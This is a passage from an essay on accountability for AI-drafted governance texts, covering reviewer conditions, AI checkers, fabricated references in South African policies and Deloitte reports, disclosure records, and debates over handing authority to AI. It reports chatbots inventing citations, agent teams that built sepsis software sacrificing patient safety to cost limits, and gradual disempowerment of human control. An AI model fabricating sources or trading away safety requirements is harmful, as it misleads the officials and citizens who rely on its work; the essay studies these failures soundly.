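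Rules can create a crumple zone even when nobody is looking for a scapegoat. American regulations make the pilot directly responsible for operating an aircraft. They also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over in an emergency. But people are bad at taking over suddenly from a machine they have been watching for hours. If the handover fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot is left to blame. Elish thinks this happened after the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people.

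Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see that it had malfunctioned, and investigators had traced the fault before the accidents became widely known. Elish expects operators to become crumple zones, taking the blame for a system's failure, mainly after sudden, well-publicised failures that visibly involve an operator.

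If a council paper contains a fabricated citation, a newspaper can report it in an afternoon, and the sign-off sheet shows who approved the paper. Suppose that person was a junior officer who had two hours to check 90 pages and no power to delay the meeting. The officer did miss the citation, but the people who set the deadline, bought the system and cut the research staff had more control over whether anyone would catch it.

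It is still fair to hold the governing body accountable, because councillors can refuse a paper, postpone a vote or demand more staff. Elish herself accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable. An officer who had a week and full authority but signed without reading also has no excuse. To decide whether a reviewer has an excuse, an investigator has to know what the reviewer was able to do.

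### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need the authority to refuse a draft so that they can act on the errors they find. Formal authority is not enough if using it is difficult. The head of libraries may approve the paper despite her doubts because rejecting it would mean cancelling a committee meeting and explaining herself to the chief executive. A council can reduce that pressure by setting the deadline for drafts well before the meeting and by making a refusal as easy to record as an approval.

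Competence helps. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners did. For a policy draft, competence includes knowing the subject and how chatbots typically go wrong. Someone who has run libraries for ten years may sense that a rent is too low, but may not suspect that a well-formatted reference is invented.

Lack of time is probably the most common problem. Green, quoted in Hindi (2025), says overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. If the library paper makes 120 factual claims and each takes three minutes to check, the full check takes six hours. A council that cannot spare six hours can check the dozen claims on which the choice of branch depends and a sample of the rest. But it has less excuse for skipping the full check if AI has reduced the drafting from three weeks to an afternoon.

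The reviewer also needs access to the sources. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify. It also reports that explanations from the AI do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong answers. *Trusting the Tool* adds that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) warns that detailed explanations can exhaust people and so encourage them to accept what they read. A draft that links each figure to its page in the accounts is therefore more useful to a reviewer than one that fluently explains its reasoning.

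Finally, the reviewer should write down a view before seeing the AI's draft. Half a page is enough to list the realistic options, the people each would affect and the facts that would change the reviewer's mind. This note should go to the final decision-maker along with the draft, because people tend to drop their first view once they see the AI's. The note is also the best protection against omissions, because it does not start from the AI's selection of topics.

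A reviewer could meet all these conditions and still miss many errors, so an organisation that relies on review should measure how many its reviewers catch. It could put ten known errors into a trial draft, including a missing option and an invented reference, and count how many the reviewer finds. This gives a rough value for *d* and shows which errors need a different check. The organisation should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who sends back every draft would score perfectly on the planted errors. Ahmed and colleagues note that people sometimes reject an accurate system after seeing it fail once.

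### Using AI to check AI drafts

An AI system can check all 120 claims without getting tired, which makes it an attractive second reviewer. Some evidence suggests that it helps. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six fictitious patients with optional advice from ChatGPT, half of which contained serious, deliberate errors. Some of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how far to trust its advice in each case. Researchers calculated the traffic light from the ratings of three language models from different families. Physicians who had this help scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not. Because they saw the traffic light and the accuracy figure together, the trial does not show how much each contributed, and the physicians still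 made the diagnoses themselves.

An AI model can't reliably check decisions if it makes up answers. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. Its report *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) put the rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

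These rates cover only the questions a model does not answer correctly, so they are not overall error rates. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other ten gives about six wrong answers. One that answers 50 correctly and guesses on only 11% of the rest gives about the same number. But the rate matters a great deal when the checker meets an invented study, which it cannot recall however much it knows. The safest arrangement is to have the checker look up each reference in a library catalogue or database and return the matching record, which a person can open, so that the check hardly depends on the model's memory.

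A second AI may also miss the same errors as the first. Two copies of one model are likely to find the same invented title plausible. A model from another company should help, but it may still miss the same errors if it learned from similar text. The checker should also not see the results of earlier checks. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from a pre-screening step can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence itself. An instruction such as "the references have already been verified, please check the argument" could therefore make the check worse.

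Adding more AI reviewers does not reliably solve the problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep costs below a level that made this impossible, so they had to choose between safety and savings. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams than for software built by single agents.

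Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap in this task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents assigned one module were less likely to test the whole system or to fix a danger they noticed outside their own module. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, let it change any part, and give the team written safety requirements. A similar arrangement worked in a task closer to policy work, where teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Adding an "ethics lead" outside the normal chain of command raised the ethical quality of Claude Opus 4.1 teams' proposals above that of a single agent's.

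The study is limited as evidence about checking because it covered only Anthropic's models, another Claude model graded the proposals, and the sepsis task measured how agents traded safety against cost more than whether they could spot a mistake. In a second software task, on recommending news articles, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly. But the result resembles what Thompson recommended for human organisations, and it suggests that a council using several AI agents should have one of them check the whole finished paper instead of asking each to comment on the others' sections.

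That agent could confirm that every reference exists and that the costs add up. If someone asked it what the paper had left out, it might well suggest moving a branch into the health centre. But it would not mention that the bus stopped running last month unless it could look that up.

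## Disclosing and recording what the AI did

The people who review a draft may not know that AI was used to write it. In several recent cases, governments published texts with invented references and learned of the problem from journalists.

### Two South African policies

On 10 April 2026, South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published its draft national AI policy, which the Cabinet had approved for public comment. According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, the organisation Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, two weeks later about problems with the draft. The next day, the news site News24 reported that at least six of the draft's 67 references were fictitious.

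Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. He called unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation", according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). A month later, iAfrica reported, he told a parliamentary committee that the department had learned of the problem from News24.

The department had suspended two officials by then. Its director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told the committee that both had since acknowledged that ChatGPT had been used to edit the document, which nobody had disclosed at the time. She also traced the references to a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish. When the committee's chair asked whether the fictitious references had come from that document, she would not confirm that they had, because the investigation was still under way.

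Committee members doubted that two officials were the whole explanation, since the draft had gone through several stages of review. Malatsi conceded that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". In September, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) quoted him as saying that his side had given "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft onwards. But his explanation of what that feedback missed became the headline of an article by Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. Looking up all 67 references, at three minutes each, would have taken one person less than three and a half hours. Looking up ten at random would have had about a 64% chance of finding at least one of six bad references.

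The suspensions were precautionary, and Jordan-Dyani stressed that they did not imply guilt. Malatsi stayed in office and answered to Parliament. The Cabinet, which had approved the draft, approved its withdrawal in June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). Seven outside experts are now reviewing the policy without pay, but the department will still write it. In May the department planned to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027, but by September Malatsi was promising only to put one before the Cabinet by the end of March.

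TechCentral noted that the communications department was the second in South Africa to suspend staff over invented references in less than a week. The first was the Department of Home Affairs, over a white paper on citizenship and immigration that the Cabinet had also approved. Briefly News' *Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucations* (2026) gives News24's count of 102 faulty references out of 148. Looking up two references at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding a faulty one.

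The Department of Home Affairs said in *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use* that somebody seemed to have generated the reference list and attached it to the white paper afterwards, because the text did not cite it. The department withdrew the list but kept the white paper, arguing that its proposals came from public consultation and work with other departments. If so, the list served only to make the paper look better researched than it was. The department also hired one law firm to run the disciplinary process and another to review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT launched. That review could easily cost more than checking the references would have.

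### Deloitte's reports for two governments

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The department published the report in July 2025. According to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025), Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found errors in the report, including references to papers that did not exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

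The government was relying on the *Australian Financial Review* to find the faults and on Deloitte to explain them. The newspaper reported academics' concerns on 22 August. The Department of Finance then questioned Deloitte about the footnotes, according to a letter from the department. Five days after the first article, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations forwarded a journalist's list of further errors to the firm, according to emails the department released.

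Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that it had used Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that provides OpenAI's models. It repaid A$97,587, or 22%, of its fee of about A$440,000, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The party complained that Deloitte had not yet apologised. Deloitte (2025) apologised five days later in a letter to the head of the employment department.

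A similar case emerged in Canada that November. Newfoundland and Labrador had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page report on the province's shortage of nurses and doctors, released in May 2025. The *Independent*, a local news outlet, found that the report cited papers that did not exist, some attributed to real researchers. Deloitte Canada said it had not used AI to write the report, only "selectively" to support a small number of citations (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*).

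By late November nobody had announced a refund, and the provincial government had not commented publicly. The government that commissioned the report had since lost office, so the ministers who could best explain why they had accepted it were no longer in charge.

Deloitte said in both cases that the corrections did not affect its findings. A finding can be correct even if the paper cited for it does not exist, but the client then needs to know what evidence supports it. In the Canadian report, the *Independent* found that Deloitte had drawn conclusions about cost-effectiveness from invented papers. That makes the firm's assurance harder to accept without seeing the replacement evidence.

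A department can suspend its own staff, but it controls a consultant mainly through the contract. A government that wants to know about AI use should therefore write contracts that require disclosure and state what happens to the fee if references are false. In Australia the firm kept more than three-quarters of its fee, which is a mild consequence for a report meant to provide independent assurance.

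### Confirmed and suspected AI use

Chatbots often invent references, so an invented reference suggests AI use, but it does not prove it, because people make up references too. Moyo (2026), in *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts*, reports that in July 2026 South Africa's Labour Court halted a disciplinary hearing against three employees of the Matjhabeng municipality. In two rulings, the chairperson had cited legal authorities inaccurately or cited ones that apparently did not exist. The judge found prima facie evidence of reliance on AI, which was enough to justify a pause while another court process examined the rulings.

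| Text | What those involved have confirmed | What is still suspected or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa's AI policy | Two officials acknowledged the use of ChatGPT in editing | Whether ChatGPT invented the references |
| South Africa's immigration white paper | The references appear to be AI "hallucinations" | Who generated them, and with what |
| Deloitte's Australian report | Deloitte used Azure OpenAI to help produce it | Which errors came from the AI |
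| Deloitte's Canadian report | Deloitte used AI for some citations | Whether AI contributed to anything else |
| Matjhabeng disciplinary rulings | Nothing | Whether the chairperson used AI at all |

The uncertainty excuses no one, because a department that publishes an invented reference has failed to check it, whoever invented it. The US health department was in the same position in the Hennepin County case. But knowing the source of an error helps prevent the next one. If the South African references came from the Chilean document, a ban on ChatGPT would not have kept them out.

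### What a useful record contains

If the officials in South Africa had kept the prompts and the Chilean document together, an investigator could probably have settled where the references came from in an afternoon. A record that allows this has seven parts:

- The system: its name and version and the dates of use, since a vendor may change a model without changing its name.
- The task: the full prompt, because the wording can frame everything that follows.
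- The sources supplied: whatever people gave the system to work from, and any important subject on which they gave it nothing.
- The changes people made: ideally a saved comparison of the first AI draft with the final text.
- The checks: what somebody verified, against which source, and what nobody verified.
- The person responsible: one name, with a note of the time and authority that person had.
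- The reasons for adoption: the decision-makers' own reasons, which may differ from those in the draft.

For the town council's library policy, the entry could fit on one page. Everything in this example is invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | Library savings policy, which the full council adopted on 14 May |
| System | The council's licensed chatbot, version 5.1, on 2 and 3 March |
| Task | "List ways to save £400,000 a year on libraries, with costs and who would lose access." All prompts are in file LS-7 |
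| Sources supplied | Three years of branch accounts, visitor counts and 1,200 consultation replies. No transport data |
| Changes | Officers added the option of moving the Eastgate branch into the health centre, noted that the bus to the central library has stopped, and corrected one rent |
| Checks | Ruth Pell looked up all 14 references and removed two that did not exist. The finance team checked every cost. Nobody checked the forecast of visitor numbers |
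| Person responsible | Ruth Pell, head of libraries, who had eight working days and could withdraw the paper |
| Reasons for adoption | Moving the Eastgate branch keeps a library within reach of residents who have lost their bus. Closing the Mill Road branch provides the rest of the saving |

The admissions are the most useful part of this entry. A councillor can see from "No transport data" where to look for omissions, and from the line about the forecast which figure they are taking on trust. The two deleted references also suggest that the chatbot's other claims need checking. An officer might leave such things out to make the paper look better, so a council should treat admissions as good work rather than hold them against the officer.

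Keeping a record like this for every email would be excessive. Bell cites researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who recommend "minimum viable governance", the least that will manage the risk, partly because people respond to heavy rules by using AI unofficially. It is sensible to require a record only for texts that a governing body will adopt or rely on for an important decision.

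### Whom to tell

Bell suggests that company boards might think it prudent to adopt policies requiring management to disclose whether it used AI in preparing its reports, advice and recommendations. Management would also explain what that use involved, including how it obtained the AI-generated information and what it did to verify it, and say whether it considers the information reliable and accurate. Bell does not present this as a legal requirement.

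The explanation of how management verified the information is probably the most valuable of the three. Suppose the finance manager of the freight company tells the board that staff checked the three comparable sales against public filings but took the growth rate from the AI. The directors then know to ask about the growth rate, which would help them make the independent assessment the Corporations Act expects. A statement that management considers the information reliable adds much less, because few managers would submit a paper they described as unreliable.

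The policy would work best if it applied to every paper, including those written without AI. If only AI-assisted papers carried a statement, readers couldn't tell whether a paper without one was written without AI or its author had forgotten to add it. The policy would also miss AI used after the papers are written, for instance when a director has a chatbot summarise them. Justice Lee's advice in *Bekier* that boards should formally govern any use of AI is broader and would cover this.

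Few outsiders could tell whether boards do any of this. Bell's researchers looked at the public reports of Australia's 21 largest listed companies in April 2026 and found that reporting on AI governance was not yet standard. Companies may have unpublished internal rules, so this finding is better evidence of transparency to shareholders than of what directors receive.

The Australian government's guidance on assessing the impact of AI puts more weight on the human decision-maker's reasoning. Its page on *Accountability* advises agencies to define how the agency or the relevant decision-maker keeps ultimate responsibility when AI analyses data or recommends an outcome. It also advises them to consider what records to keep of the decision-maker's reasoning when a decision requires discretion, so that people can contest it. If the tax office had kept such a record in *Pintarich*, it would have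 shown in 2014 that nobody had yet considered the interest, and someone might have noticed that the letter implied otherwise. However, the guidance only advises agencies to consider these measures, so an agency could follow it without adopting any of them.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard calls for public bodies to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. Each record has a short summary of what the tool does and why the body uses it, and a longer part covering who owns the tool, how it fits into the decision, and its human oversight, data and risks. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, but compliance was slow. In March 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee complained that only 33 records had been published by the start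 of that year.

These records describe tools rather than the particular texts produced with them. A farmer might learn from one that the agriculture ministry uses a chatbot to draft policy, but not that the chatbot wrote the eligibility rule on page six of a particular policy or that nobody checked it. To find that out, the farmer would need the ministry's record of that policy and a right to see it.

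### Minutes and logs

Minutes are often the only official record of why a body adopted a text, and AI now drafts many of them. Bell draws on *Effective Board Minutes and the Use of AI* (2025), a joint statement by the Australian Institute of Company Directors and the Governance Institute of Australia. It says minutes should give the key points of the discussion and the broad reasons for decisions, but don't have to report the whole debate or each director's contribution.

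AI transcription makes it easy to record far more than that. Bell worries that directors will speak less freely if a complete transcript exists, because the other side in a lawsuit might obtain it. The company could also accidentally lose the right to keep legal advice confidential. One supplier, Govenda, advertises that users can delete the transcript once its software has turned it into minutes.

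Deleting the transcript protects frank discussion, but it also removes the best evidence of whether the minutes are accurate. An AI asked to write minutes from a rambling discussion might produce a tidy reason that no director gave. If the directors approve those minutes without reading them closely, the company's official reason for its policy will be one the AI made up. A board can reduce this risk by having someone who attended the meeting compare the reasons in the draft minutes with the transcript before anyone deletes it. The board should also suspend deletion as soon as it expects a dispute. Deleting records after that can look very bad, as it did when Krafton's chief executive deleted his chats with ChatGPT.

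Faulty memory is less likely to distort logs of what an AI system did than minutes, but ordinary logs are less reliable than they seem. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, point out that developers built them for debugging, so nobody can rely on them to identify an entry's author, show the true order of events or reveal gaps. They are also hard to read. In a benchmark Du and Chen cite, the best methods that use an AI judge identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time, and the step where it went wrong only 14.2% of the time.

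They propose that each participant, human or AI, sign every message with a digital key and list the earlier messages it acts on. The system regularly seals the messages with a mathematical fingerprint, so anyone can check whether they were changed later. Deleted messages make the result more uncertain but never count as evidence of anyone's innocence. The last principle would be useful even for a council that keeps its records in a folder. If the prompts for a disputed paper are missing, nobody should conclude that the officer did nothing wrong.

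Du and Chen designed the system mainly for fleets of robots, and it would be disproportionate for a library paper. It makes more sense where several AI agents research, write and revise a policy with little supervision. It also requires all influence to pass through the recorded channel, which often won't happen in institutions. An officer who pastes a paragraph into a chatbot on their own phone leaves no trace in the council's log, however secure it is.

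### The cost of admitting AI use

Any disclosure rule relies on people to admit uses of AI that a log will not catch, and they risk losing trust if they do. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people consistently trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who disclosed nothing. The disclosers included professors, managers, analysts, designers and an investment fund.

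Schilke and Reimann attribute this mainly to legitimacy, because people felt that using AI departed from how such work should be done. The loss persisted however the disclosure was worded and whether it was voluntary or compulsory. It was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology or thought it accurate.

People lost even more trust when somebody else exposed the use of AI. This gives officers a reason to disclose, but only if they think exposure is likely enough. Suppose an officer who discloses loses an amount of trust *D*, one who hides the use of AI and is exposed loses a larger amount *E*, and the chance of exposure is *p*. An officer who hides it loses *pE* on average, so a self-interested officer will hide it whenever *p* is less than *D*/*E*. If exposure is twice as damaging as disclosure, hiding is better for the officer as long as the chance of exposure is below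 one half.

Invented references are one of the main signs of AI use, so officers who check their drafts carefully are less likely to be found out and have more reason not to disclose that they used AI. If they stay silent, labelled texts will tend to be worse than AI-assisted texts in general, which would make readers trust labelled texts even less.

An institution can change these incentives by keeping prompts on its own systems and auditing a few papers a month, which makes concealed AI use more likely to be discovered. It can also punish concealment without punishing use. South Africa's communications department took this approach when it told Parliament that using AI was not misconduct in itself, and that the problem was using it without disclosing it or checking the sources. The Home Affairs department also plans to require AI declarations, but it headed its announcement "suspends two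 officials over AI use". An official who reads only that heading may well conclude that it is safer not to disclose AI use.

The experiments measured how much people trusted the discloser, not whether the work deserved trust, so they do not show that disclosure is a mistake. If councillors read a paper more sceptically because a chatbot drafted it, that may be what the council needs. The loss of trust is unfair only when the officer's checks have made the paper as reliable as one written by hand and readers discount it anyway. A good record helps with this because it gives readers something to judge besides the word "AI".

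### Labels that inform and labels that shift blame

A label is useful if a reader can act on it. *South Africa's AI policy cited fake research created by AI* ends with a note from its author, the legal scholar Mashinini. She says that she drafted the article herself, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to make it more readable, verified the substance and sources, and takes full responsibility for the contents. A reader learns from this that a mistake in the wording might come from the AI, that a false source would be her own failure, and whom to contact about either.

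A council paper might carry the footer "This document may contain AI-generated content. Please verify important information." Readers can't tell from this which parts the AI wrote or what anyone has checked, and 40,000 residents are left to do work that one officer should have done. The footer could also make the council feel safer about publishing an unchecked draft. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer the wrong fare rule and linked to a page with the correct one, but the tribunal still held the airline liable for the wrong answer. A general warning probably wouldn't protect a council much either, at least when people reasonably rely on what it has published.

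Even a specific label has limits, because warning people that an assistant was slanted did not stop it from changing what they thought. Telling councillors that AI proposed the three options on the page will not by itself make them think of a fourth. Disclosure is most useful to people with the time and power to investigate, such as auditors, journalists and opposition councillors, and the full record helps them more than the label does.

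### Whether an AI can be an author

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, some researchers listed it as a co-author of their academic papers. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, tells journals not to accept chatbots as authors because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Researchers must disclose how they used AI and take responsibility for the result themselves.

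The rule treats authorship as both a claim to credit and a promise to answer questions about the work. Authors can usually make both honestly. But if a chatbot devises a paper's main argument and a researcher checks it, the researcher can honestly promise to answer for the argument without being able to claim to have thought of it. If the researcher discloses the chatbot's role, readers know where the argument came from, and the researcher must still answer for it.

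Having someone to question matters less for a mathematical proof than for most texts, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, whoever wrote it. No comparable method can check a decision to close the Mill Road branch, because that decision depends on how the council weighs savings against access. If the council listed the chatbot as the policy's author, residents might learn something about who chose the words, but they would still have to take their complaints to the councillors.

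## Whether better AI judgement is a reason to let AI decide

Governing bodies hold their powers for other people's benefit. Trustees must serve their charity's beneficiaries, and councillors must serve their residents. If an AI system would make better decisions for those people, a governing body that keeps the decisions for itself seems to put its own position ahead of their interests.

Suppose the agriculture ministry's AI system would decide 95% of its 3,000 flood claims correctly. Officials who review its recommendations catch some mistakes but overrule more right answers than wrong ones, so only 90% of the final decisions are correct and 150 more farmers get a wrong one. An official can answer for those mistakes, but most of the farmers would presumably rather have had the right decision. People also have faults that a machine might lack. An AI system, for example, would probably not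 have held a grudge against the highest bidder for the charity's land.

This argument assumes that people make a better AI's decisions worse, and that accuracy matters more than who decides.

### What happens when people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, AI did alone, and the two did together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

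The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Two of the experiments show this pattern clearly because they used the same design and AIs that were equally accurate.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
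|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

Most of those experiments did not involve generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later automated review by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on experiments that did, and its results are similar. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is less certain because it rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. Results also varied widely between experiments, and AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data with only limited human checks.

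Some recent experiments had better results. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and they improved even on questions it could not solve by itself. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied a task closer to officials' work, the checks a court makes before ruling against a defendant who has not responded. The AI beat unassisted people on every requirement they checked, but people with the AI generally did better than either alone and caught most of its mistakes. So involving people does not always worsen the results of a better AI, though a much better one would leave them less to correct.

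People who consult an AI sometimes count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know, even when both draw on the same information. An official who has seen a photograph of a flooded barn may feel more certain after reading the AI's recommendation, even though the AI relied on the same photograph.

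Another problem is that people often ignore good advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found that people who disagreed with an AI that was right adopted its answer only 34% of the time. They tested an alternative, similar to the procedure Agudo and colleagues proposed, in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. However, Berger and colleagues calculated this by recombining judgements people had already made, so they did not test how a tie-breaker behaves in a real office. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases.

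Separate judgement stops improving accuracy once the AI is accurate enough. Suppose each person is right with probability *h*, independently of the other and of the AI. Berger and colleagues' simplified model then implies that the procedure beats the AI alone only if the AI's accuracy is below *h*²/(*h*² + (1 − *h*)²). For people who are right 70% of the time, the limit is about 84%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, adding two such people lowers accuracy to about 87%. There could still be other reasons to include them, but some farmers would get a wrong decision where the AI alone would have been right.

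### Which decisions have a right answer

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review drew most of its results from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. Many such tasks have a known correct answer, such as whether a hotel review is fake. An inspector could similarly check whether a farmer's barn had flooded, but not whether the compensation scheme should cover tenants as well as landowners, because that depends on whose losses the public ought to share.

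Most policies mix the two kinds of question. The town council's library paper contains a forecast of visitor numbers, which the council can check a year later. It also weighs longer journeys for residents without cars against a saving for everyone who pays council tax. If an AI forecasts visits much better than the officers do, the council has good reason to rely on its forecast. But the AI's accuracy is weak evidence of how it would weigh the journeys against the money.

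Policymakers also learn little from their results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies in the 2024 review and found tentative signs that people and AI worked together better when people learned how their decisions had turned out. A council never learns what would have happened if it had closed a different branch. This makes it harder for councillors to improve and for anyone to show that an AI would have chosen better.

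### Four replies to the argument

Many people think they are owed a decision-maker they can question and remove. On this view, they would still be owed one if the AI were reliably better, because superior ability does not by itself give anyone authority. A brilliant surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient, and a more competent candidate who loses an election does not take office. The argument has less force in institutions where the people affected cannot remove the decision-makers. Residents can vote out councillors, but a charity's beneficiaries usually cannot remove its trustees and have to rely on a regulator. Residents also do not expect a councillor to time each traffic light, as long as the council answers for the system that does. The argument therefore supports keeping an accountable body in control of the AI more than having people make every decision.

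A second reply is that communities choose their goals rather than discover them. If so, an AI cannot be better at setting goals in the way it can be better at spotting fake reviews. An AI might predict what residents want more accurately than their councillors do, but somebody would still have to decide whether to follow the majority or give extra weight to those with the most to lose. The method of counting votes can also change the result, as it did for the three trustees whose votes on two conditions approved a grant that most of them opposed.

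Someone who believes that questions of fairness have correct answers could object that a good enough AI might find them. It might, but residents who disagreed would have no list of correct answers to check it against. They might also be entitled to make their own mistakes, as adults are in much of their private lives. That entitlement would hold however good the AI became, unless accuracy about fairness is enough to override people's say in how they live together.

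If many institutions follow the same AI model, they can all make the same mistake. Suppose 200 councils each have an independent 10% chance of making a serious mistake. On average 20 will make one, and the chance that all 200 do is practically zero. If they all follow one AI that has a 5% chance of making the mistake, the average falls to ten, but there is a 5% chance that all 200 make it. People might reasonably prefer more frequent mistakes to that risk, particularly if councils that avoid a mistake can help those that do not. But a better model would reduce the risk, and councils could use different models. The risk is therefore a reason for variety and does not show that people should decide.

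Finally, authority may be hard to take back. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as AI replaces human work and thinking, it can weaken the ways people control large institutions, such as voting and consumer choice, without any sudden takeover. If an AI sets the library budget for ten years, the council keeps the legal power to resume the job but may have no officers left who know how to do it. Contracting work out to consultants can have the same effect. A reliably better AI makes this more likely, because it gives the council less reason to keep those officers. The council might want the job back if residents' priorities change or the vendor replaces the model with a worse one. This is a reason to keep the ability to decide without the AI, even if the AI's judgement is better.

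### The dispute among AI companies

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly over these questions. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare it to giving up driving once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer. They think it would be irrational, or even unethical, to refuse to hand over control to a system that prevents disasters better than any person can.

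Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing over governance "a terrible idea" and his view of automating tasks "mixed". He thinks automation could save many lives, but that some uses may have to slow or stop, for example to give people time to adapt to job losses. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) adds that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which greater efficiency does not justify giving up self-determination.

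Amodei's distinction is useful because his examples of tasks mostly have measurable results. But an institution's work includes both tasks and governing. Assessing a flooded barn is a task, while deciding which farmers deserve compensation is a small piece of governing. A minister who tells an AI agent to "improve the compensation scheme" hands over both, though the instruction looks like a single task.

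Mills cites a 2024 essay in which Amodei described an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. That sounds like AI governing, although he presented it as one possibility and said the distribution could derive from human values. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, which directly rejects, for those cases, the argument that AI should decide because it performs better. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

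Amodei's rivals have stated similar positions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, opposed a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without changing their products. The slogan settles little, since a board can call a system a tool and still adopt whatever it writes. On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would keep the argument for letting AI decide from becoming overwhelming, but AI already does better than people at some of the narrower institutional tasks.

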